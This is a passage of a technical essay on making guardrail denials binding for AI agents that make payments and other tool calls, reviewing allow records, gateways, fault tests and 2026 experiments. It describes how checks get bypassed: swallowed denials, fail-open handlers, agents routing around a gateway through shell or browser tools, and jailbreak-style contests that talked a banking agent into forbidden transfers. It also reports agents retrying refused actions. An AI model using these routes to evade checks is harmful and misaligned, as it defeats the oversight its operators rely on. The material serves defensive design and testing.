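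These rules are hard to follow, even for Joshi, who wrote them. Joshi's own desktop program, Crewroom, met 11 items on a 30-item checklist and failed 14. Joshi didn't test the other five. One of the failed items requires the program to apply refusals before it consults its permission mode or asks a person for approval.

### Permission before payment

A dispatcher that looks for denials pays when it finds none. The stricter rule is to pay only when it finds an approval, which also covers failed checks. The approval is an *allow record*, valid for one exact action, for a short time, and only once. In outline:

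1. The dispatcher writes the proposed tool call in a standard form, with all default values filled in, and sends it to the guardrail with the run's identifier.
2. If the guardrail approves the call, it saves an allow record. The record contains a fingerprint of the tool, arguments and run, along with the policy version, an expiry time and a unique number. After a denial or a failure, the guardrail saves no allow record.
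3. When the program asks to pay, the dispatcher computes the fingerprint again from the payment it is about to make.
4. In one database transaction, the dispatcher looks for a matching record that is unexpired and unused, and marks it as used. If there is no such record, or the transaction fails, the dispatcher stops.
5. The dispatcher makes the payment, gives the bank the record's unique number, and saves the result.

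In simplified Python, the last three steps replace version A's `send`:

```python
def send(payment, run):
    wanted = fingerprint("send_payment", payment, run.id)
    record = allow_records.use_once(wanted)
    if record is None:
        raise NotPermitted(payment)
    bank.transfer(payment, key=record.number)
```

If the database fails, `use_once` raises an exception and the program never reaches the transfer.

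| What happens | Usable allow record? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| the guardrail denies the payment, and a handler swallows the exception | no | none |
| the guardrail crashes or times out before deciding | no | none |
| the guardrail model's answer is unreadable | no | none |
| somebody deletes the call to the guardrail | no | none |
| the supplier's account number changes after the approval | no, the fingerprint differs | none |
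| the dispatcher crashes after step 4 but before paying | no, it is already used | none without a new check |
| the dispatcher crashes just after paying | no, it is already used | one, which the guardrail approved |

Versions A, B and C no longer make payments without permission, even if nobody repairs their handlers. Version B's retry queue can call `send` repeatedly, but no payment goes through because there is still no allow record.

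The guardrail may finish after the program has timed out waiting for it. If it then denies the payment, there is still no allow record. If it approves, a later attempt may succeed, which is fine because the guardrail approved that exact payment.

The weak point is step 2. Gemini CLI's check turns an unreadable reply into an approval. If a check like that issued the allow records, the dispatcher would make the payment after an unreadable reply. This design therefore protects against failed checks only if the guardrail requires a clear approval before it issues an allow record.

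*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies the Open Agent Passport, whose algorithm allows a tool call only in its last line, after the call has passed every test. The algorithm denies the call if the agent's credential is inactive or doesn't list the tool, if no policy covers the tool, if the agent's owner hasn't proved their identity well enough, or if the call breaks a rule. Under the specification, some calls go to a person for approval, though the reference software doesn't implement that yet.

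The specification relies on the surrounding framework to call the check correctly. Uchibeke lists LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback as one connection point, but a denial raised there as an exception has no effect unless the developer has changed LangChain's default.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to the full procedure. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. Just before the action, a trusted component rebuilds the request, and a gate compares it with the pass. In a single database transaction, the gate marks the pass as used, updates any spending limit and saves a receipt. Wang warns that separate regional databases could each accept a copy of the same pass, so a company with two data centres needs one shared record of used passes.

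Matching the payment's details may not be enough if the facts behind the approval have changed. For example, the company may have since suspended the supplier that owns the approved account. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the permission also contains a fingerprint of the outside facts that the decision relied on. If those facts have changed, the program has to request permission again, choose a safer action or involve a person.

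### One approval, two payments

A single-use permission doesn't by itself prevent a double payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks to make the transfer again. If the approval service records only which permissions the agent has used, it issues a new one and the money goes out twice.

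This is likely enough to matter. Xu and colleagues ran agents through 10,152 simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. Their remedy, CapLease, ties permission to the user's confirmation. A repeated request gets the existing record, even if the program has restarted or another agent is asking. The record moves through three states:

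```text
ISSUED  →  PREPARED  →  COMMITTED
```

The program has to move the record to `PREPARED` before it contacts the bank, and only one process can make that change. If the user withdraws permission first, the payment can't start. If the program crashes after that change, it resumes with the same record and the same number for the bank. It moves the record to `COMMITTED` once it has the bank's receipt.

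If *b* is the number of payments that the user confirmed, the design guarantees

payments made ≤ payments started ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the bank recognizes a repeated number and returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Otherwise, the program can't guarantee a single payment, however carefully it keeps its own records.

If the bank doesn't recognize repeated numbers, the program should try to find out what happened before sending anything else. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) simulated refunds on LangGraph and Temporal, two systems that can resume interrupted agents, and compared four recovery policies in 42 scenarios on each. When the program retried with its old permission, it issued too many refunds in 12 scenarios. When it looked up the first refund and never sent another, it issued no extra refunds, but six scenarios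 remained unresolved. Someone has to handle such cases by hand, which is slow but better than guessing.

### A gateway that holds the credentials

An allow record protects only the payments that go through the dispatcher. If the application also has the bank's password, a colleague can add an "urgent payment" feature that calls the bank directly. Moving the password to a separate *gateway* prevents this. The application sends payment requests to the gateway, which runs the check and contacts the bank.

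If version A swallowed the gateway's refusal and called `send`, the call would only submit another request to the gateway. If the gateway crashed or timed out before paying, no other part of the system could make the payment. This design removes both faults for every action that requires the gateway's credentials.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on its own host, where the agent has no login and can't read or change the policy. The agent refers to each password by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real one only after it has authorized the call. By default, the gateway only returns a decision, and the application makes the call. A denial arrives as a protocol error, which is hard to mistake for a result, but a badly written error handler can still swallow it. The refusal is binding only if a developer both turns on forwarding, so that the gateway makes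 the call itself, and keeps the credentials off the agent's host.

Two other published designs also put the check where the action happens. In *CapSeal* (2026), a *broker* keeps passwords and keys away from the agent, and it both grants and enforces permissions. A server that follows the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) saves a proposed action as a draft and executes it only if the rules allow. Otherwise, it returns the draft with a fixed reason code. If the invoice agent ignored that code, the payment would remain a draft.

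The main weakness is any other route to the same effect. Kodathala tested two agent systems that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- scan the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's
- put the agent on a network whose only way out is the gateway
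- keep all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool which avoids it can't log in anywhere

Even then, the invoice agent might have a browser already logged in to the bank's website. It might also have permission to change a supplier's account number in the accounting system before a scheduled payment, which would redirect the money without a call to `send`. Developers have to list the ways an agent can move money, and they will probably miss some. Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound constraint "does not fail at all", but that is true only if the program lacks the capability.

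Kodathala acknowledges that a gateway can also approve a series of calls that are harmless individually but together do something nobody wanted. The gateway is also another service to run. If it goes down, all payments stop, and an intruder who takes over its host gets every password on it.

### Testing that nothing happened

All of these designs can pass the same test: make the guardrail refuse or fail, and check at the receiving end that nothing happened. For the invoice agent, the receiving end is a fake bank that records every transfer:

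```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", [deny, time_out, crash, blank, garbled])
def test_no_payment(fault):
    bank = FakeBank()
    guardrail = FakeGuardrail(fault)
    run_agent(ScriptedModel(propose=payment), guardrail, bank)
    run_retry_queue()
    assert guardrail.received == [payment]
    assert bank.transfers == []
```

The test uses a scripted model because a real one might never propose the payment, and the test would then pass without testing anything. It runs the retry queue because version B pays on the second attempt. The `guardrail.received` line is for a system that checks each payment once. If retries repeat the check, the test should expect more than one entry.

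A second test should have the guardrail approve the payment and check that exactly one transfer occurs. Otherwise, an agent that can never pay would pass the tests. Developers should also confirm that a test fails when they delete the guardrail call.

| Injected event | Expected transfers | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| denial | 0 | a swallowed exception or an unread flag |
| timeout or crash | 0 | a handler that fails open |
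| blank or garbled answer | 0 | code that accepts anything except "No" |
| denial, then a restart | 0 | a denial held only in memory |
| denial, then a hand-off to a helper | 0 | a helper that starts with an empty record |
| approval, then a lost reply from the bank | 1 | a retry that pays twice |
| approval | 1 | a test that never reaches the payment |

The team needs to run these tests for every guardrail and every route to a payment. If the team has chosen to let an action fail open, the expected number in the timeout row changes, and the test documents that choice.

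In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, a stand-in tool recorded whether each call ran, so the tests didn't rely on the policy software's own reports. The tests included deliberate faults, one of which made a connection forward calls that the policy had denied. They caught this fault in all 170 cases where it could make a difference.

Another deliberate fault in that study deleted a call's arguments on the way to the policy server. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision was the same anyway, and the tests caught the fault only by comparing what the server received with what the caller had sent. The `guardrail.received` line in the test above is there to catch this fault, since a guardrail that correctly approves one payment without seeing the amount may wrongly approve another.

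*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults at the boundaries between an agent and its tools, models and guardrails. These faults delay or corrupt responses, raise exceptions and override guardrail decisions. The method doesn't change the agent's own code, so a team could use it on an existing agent they would rather not modify.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test in which an agent acts on a withdrawn permission. The system must record a denial, and nothing in the outside world may change. Restarts also need their own tests. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted their system 12,000 times at twelve points, and found no duplicate effects when the receiving service recognized repeated requests. Joshi recommends repeating some stop tests thirty times because timing-dependent faults may appear only occasionally.

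### What the stricter designs cost

Latency is the easiest drawback to measure. A local rule takes a fraction of a millisecond to check, a call to a cloud service takes about 50 milliseconds, and a guardrail that is itself a model usually takes longer. This delay hardly matters for a payment, but it matters more for a coding agent that makes hundreds of small tool calls. Wang shortens the last step by preparing permission early, which works for a scheduled payment whose details are final. The preparation still takes time, and it is wasted if the payment changes.

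Exact permission also makes an agent less flexible. If a supplier corrects an invoice by one cent, the old permission no longer matches and the agent has to ask again. A developer could instead allow any payment to that supplier below a certain limit, but a mistaken or manipulated model could then make wrong payments up to that limit. I expect most teams to want exact permission for large or unusual payments and a capped allowance for routine ones, though this is my judgment of the tradeoff and no study here tests it.

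*False blocks* cause more trouble when refusals last. Kodathala's gateway, which allowed payments only to known recipients, blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. A stored denial would keep blocking that payment until someone cleared the denial. That person should see the exact payment and the reason it was denied, and the clearance should cover only that payment. If "always allow" is the easiest choice on the approval screen, one false block can lead to a permanent gap in the guardrail.

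Faults, as well as denials, can stop an action. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail that blocks a call if it can't complete its checks, faults in the connecting software or infrastructure accounted for 72 of 1,702 stopped calls (about 4%). A system should store these separately from denials because it can repeat a failed check automatically once the fault has passed, while a denial waits for a person.

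A company that requires an allow record for every payment can still make some payments during an outage. While the main guardrail is down, a simple backup check can issue allow records for small payments to regular suppliers. Each record shows that the backup approved the payment, so the company can review those payments afterwards.

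## Experiments with checks placed at the tool call

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers put a check between a model and its tools. The checks stopped the actions they were meant to stop, and in two of the experiments the agents also finished more of their tasks.

### Whether a check helps an agent finish its work

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that denials raised an agent's success rate in τ²-bench, even though each denial interrupts the agent. τ²-bench is a public test in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that isn't eligible for cancellation, no tool reports an error, but the task fails because the booking database is now wrong. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o mini, an older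 and smaller model, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

The researchers added four *gates*, short programs that compare each proposed change with the database and the policy before the tool runs. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason in place of a result. They ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates:

| Model | Success without gates | Success with gates |
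|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 15 runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, not repeated | 61.2% | 71.6% |

For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker because its margin of error extends almost to a gain of zero.

The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. Gates didn't help on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the policy. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected retries.

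Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well as the gates. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails with safety instructions in the prompt, using six models and 580 scenarios from areas such as email, finance and customer service. The guardrails gave the agent feedback and allowed two retries before blocking a call for good. Compared with no defence, they raised the models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions changed the scores by between −0.3 and 5.5 points. The guardrails did better for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, they turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures.

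These guardrails look for bad arguments, skipped steps and needless calls, so the experiment tests competence more than security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and graded the results. Its grades matched those of human graders in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a guardrail that judges tool calls by the same standard as the grader still has an advantage it wouldn't have in a real office. In both experiments, the agent also received a reason with each rejection, so some of the improvement may come from the reason instead of the block.

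### How well the checks stop forbidden actions

The security result for the Open Agent Passport, the specification that allows a tool call only after it has passed every test, comes from a public contest that Uchibeke ran. Contestants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at the easiest level and in none of 879 attempts at the hardest.

The Passport was in use at both levels, so this does not compare an agent with the check to an agent without it. The Passport's policy allowed payments to anyone at the easiest level and no payments at the hardest, where an agent with a broken payment tool would also have scored zero. Contestants also chose which levels to attempt, so the groups at the two levels may have differed.

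A later experiment supplied the missing comparison. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with the check on and off. At the three middle levels, the policy allowed payments only to listed recipients:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
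| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Here the zero is informative, because the agents were still making payments that the policy allowed. But the 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of the contest's sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore bases the margin of error on sessions instead of runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.38% per session. Every request in the data came from an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the check would block an honest customer. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, though most of the data is public and other researchers can recalculate the main results.

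The replay also showed that models often try again after a denial. At the hardest level, they made 9,385 payment attempts in 4,960 runs, and the check denied every one.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) tested checks on 10,000 proposed changes to a simulated cloud system, of which 2,500 were unsafe. Fixed rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe changes, such as deleting a database in use. A second check blocked the other 175 because the agent's stated reason didn't match the facts. For example, the agent proposed shutting down servers for overheating when their temperature was normal. All 7,500 safe changes went ahead.

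A perfect score on both counts probably means the cases were easy for these rules. He and Yu chose the cases themselves, don't name the model behind the unsafe requests, and didn't run the system without the check. Without that comparison, the number of blocked calls can greatly overstate the harm prevented. *LEANGUARD* replayed unguarded runs of τ²-bench and found hundreds of calls that its guardrail would have denied, but only 33 of them had gone through and changed anything.

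### What the delay figures include

Uchibeke's first paper reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds for the Passport, but this covers only the server's processing time, not the time a request takes to travel between the agent and the server. Running the check on the agent's own machine avoids that trip but took 174 milliseconds, because of the overhead of running it as a separate Python process.

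In the replay experiment, any delay from the check was too small to detect. A typical run with Claude Fable 5.1 took 18.4 seconds without the check and 17.8 seconds with it. The experiment used a local copy of the policy rules, so it didn't measure the cloud service's delay either.

He and Yu report a median check time of 12.4 milliseconds, with 95% of checks finishing within 21.7 milliseconds. The time also depends on the route to the check. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, which ran all its tests on one laptop, the median for the same policy server ranged from 39.5 milliseconds through a wrapper inside the agent's program to 91.8 milliseconds through a gateway.

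Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Naik and colleagues report how much delay their checks add. The airline gates only read a database and apply fixed rules, so they are probably fast. The guardrails of Naik and colleagues make three simultaneous requests to a model before each step that uses tools, and again after each correction, so they probably add much more time than the other checks.

### Whether host code could have ignored the denials

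In all of these experiments, a denied call didn't run, and the agent couldn't change that by ignoring the message it got back. The researchers had put the check where the tool call runs, or had kept the credentials away from the agent:

| Experiment | What keeps the denial in force | Did the researchers make the check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | the modified dispatcher doesn't call the tool | no |
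| Naik and colleagues | the modified framework reads a flag and withholds the call | no |
| He and Yu | only the control system has the credentials | no |
| Uchibeke, contest | the framework waits for the check's approval | only with malformed requests |
| Uchibeke, replay | the dispatcher doesn't run a denied call | no |

The only check failures in the table come from the contest, where contestants caused 173 malformed requests with missing fields or values of the wrong type. The check denied all of them. None of the five experiments tested what happens when the check times out or crashes.

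Such a test would have been especially useful for the airline gates. If a gate raises an exception, the dispatcher records the error and runs the call anyway. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a faulty gate wouldn't block good calls, but a bug in the cancellation gate could silently bring back the failures it was meant to prevent. The system that He and Yu describe instead denies an action after any fault, but they don't report testing it.

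Yang (2026) did test failures of the check in *AgentTrust*, which examines an agent's commands and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Thirteen of its automated tests cover its safety rules for failures. For example, it must return "review" instead of "allow" if its own code raises an exception or it can't reach the model it consults. But the host code still has to read that verdict, and Version C of the payment program would ignore it and pay.

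To grade a task in the airline experiment, τ²-bench repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the database, which has no gates, so a cancellation that a gate had blocked could have gone through. Reddy and colleagues noticed this and removed blocked calls from the record before grading. A company that replays an agent's log to recover from a crash could easily run blocked calls on its real database without noticing.

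### Studies that come close

None of these experiments measures how often host code swallows a denial. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* comes closest because one of its deliberate faults forwards denied calls, but it measures whether a set of tests detects this fault, not how often developers introduce it. Its requests were artificial, with no live agent, and one person built the policy server, the connections and the tests.

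*When Agentic Executions Fail* reports an experiment that overrode a guardrail's decision in 25 runs of five multi-agent systems, then asked other models to work out from the logs what had gone wrong. No model listed the bypass among its top three guesses in more than one of the 25 cases. But those logs showed a false approval, whereas a swallowed denial usually leaves a recorded denial followed by the forbidden action, which should be easier to find.

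Other papers cover related faults. *guardscope* (2026) compares a check's records with activity observed by the operating system to find actions the check never examined. It identifies 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. Five of them bypass every kind of check except one inside the operating system's kernel, although the test runs covered only four of the 15 routes. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes injecting timeouts, garbled output and half-finished writes into an agent's tools rather than its policy check.

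### The missing experiment

These benchmarks can't show how often application code loses a denial, because the researchers who design a check know what its answer means and connect it correctly. The fault arises when someone else adds the check to a program that already has its own retries and error handlers. Each benchmark also tests only one or a few connections between a check and a program, even if it sends thousands of attacks through them. Weng and colleagues tested other people's code, but they looked for many kinds of fault and didn't compare ways of delivering a denial.

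An experiment on swallowed denials would need many connections by many developers:

1. Give each developer the same working invoice agent, including its catch-all handlers and retry queue, and ask them to add a guardrail that stops forbidden payments.
2. Assign each developer at random to one of three guardrails with the same policy. One raises an exception to deny a payment, one sets a flag, and one issues a permission that the payment function requires.
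3. Run every finished program against a fake bank. Make the guardrail approve a payment, deny one, time out, crash and return an unreadable answer.
4. Count the programs that send a payment without approval, the programs that fail to send an approved one, and the delay each guardrail adds.

The developers shouldn't know in advance that the experiment is about lost denials, or they will check for them more carefully than usual. The first runs should use a scripted model to propose the payments, so that every program faces the same test. Later runs should use real models, because they may retry a refused payment or look for another way to make it.

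The three guardrails should differ most after a denial, and the required permission should lose the fewest denials. The ranking could be different for timeouts, because a program that ignores flags may still stop on a timeout, as version C does.

The sample size is the number of programs, because running the same program repeatedly would probably trigger the same handler behavior every time. Suppose 10% of programs lose a denial when it arrives as an exception and 2% lose one when payment requires permission. The experiment would need about 135 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Coding agents could write some of the programs cheaply, but their mistakes may differ from people's, so the results for agent-written and human-written programs should stay separate.

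Researchers could run a smaller study by adding a test guardrail to existing open-source agents, such as the 40 that Weng and colleagues examined. The guardrail would raise an exception just before a harmless tool call, and the researchers would count how many agents make the call anyway. This would measure how often existing handlers swallow an exception. It couldn't measure how often flags go unread, because the agents' developers have had no chance to write code that reads them.
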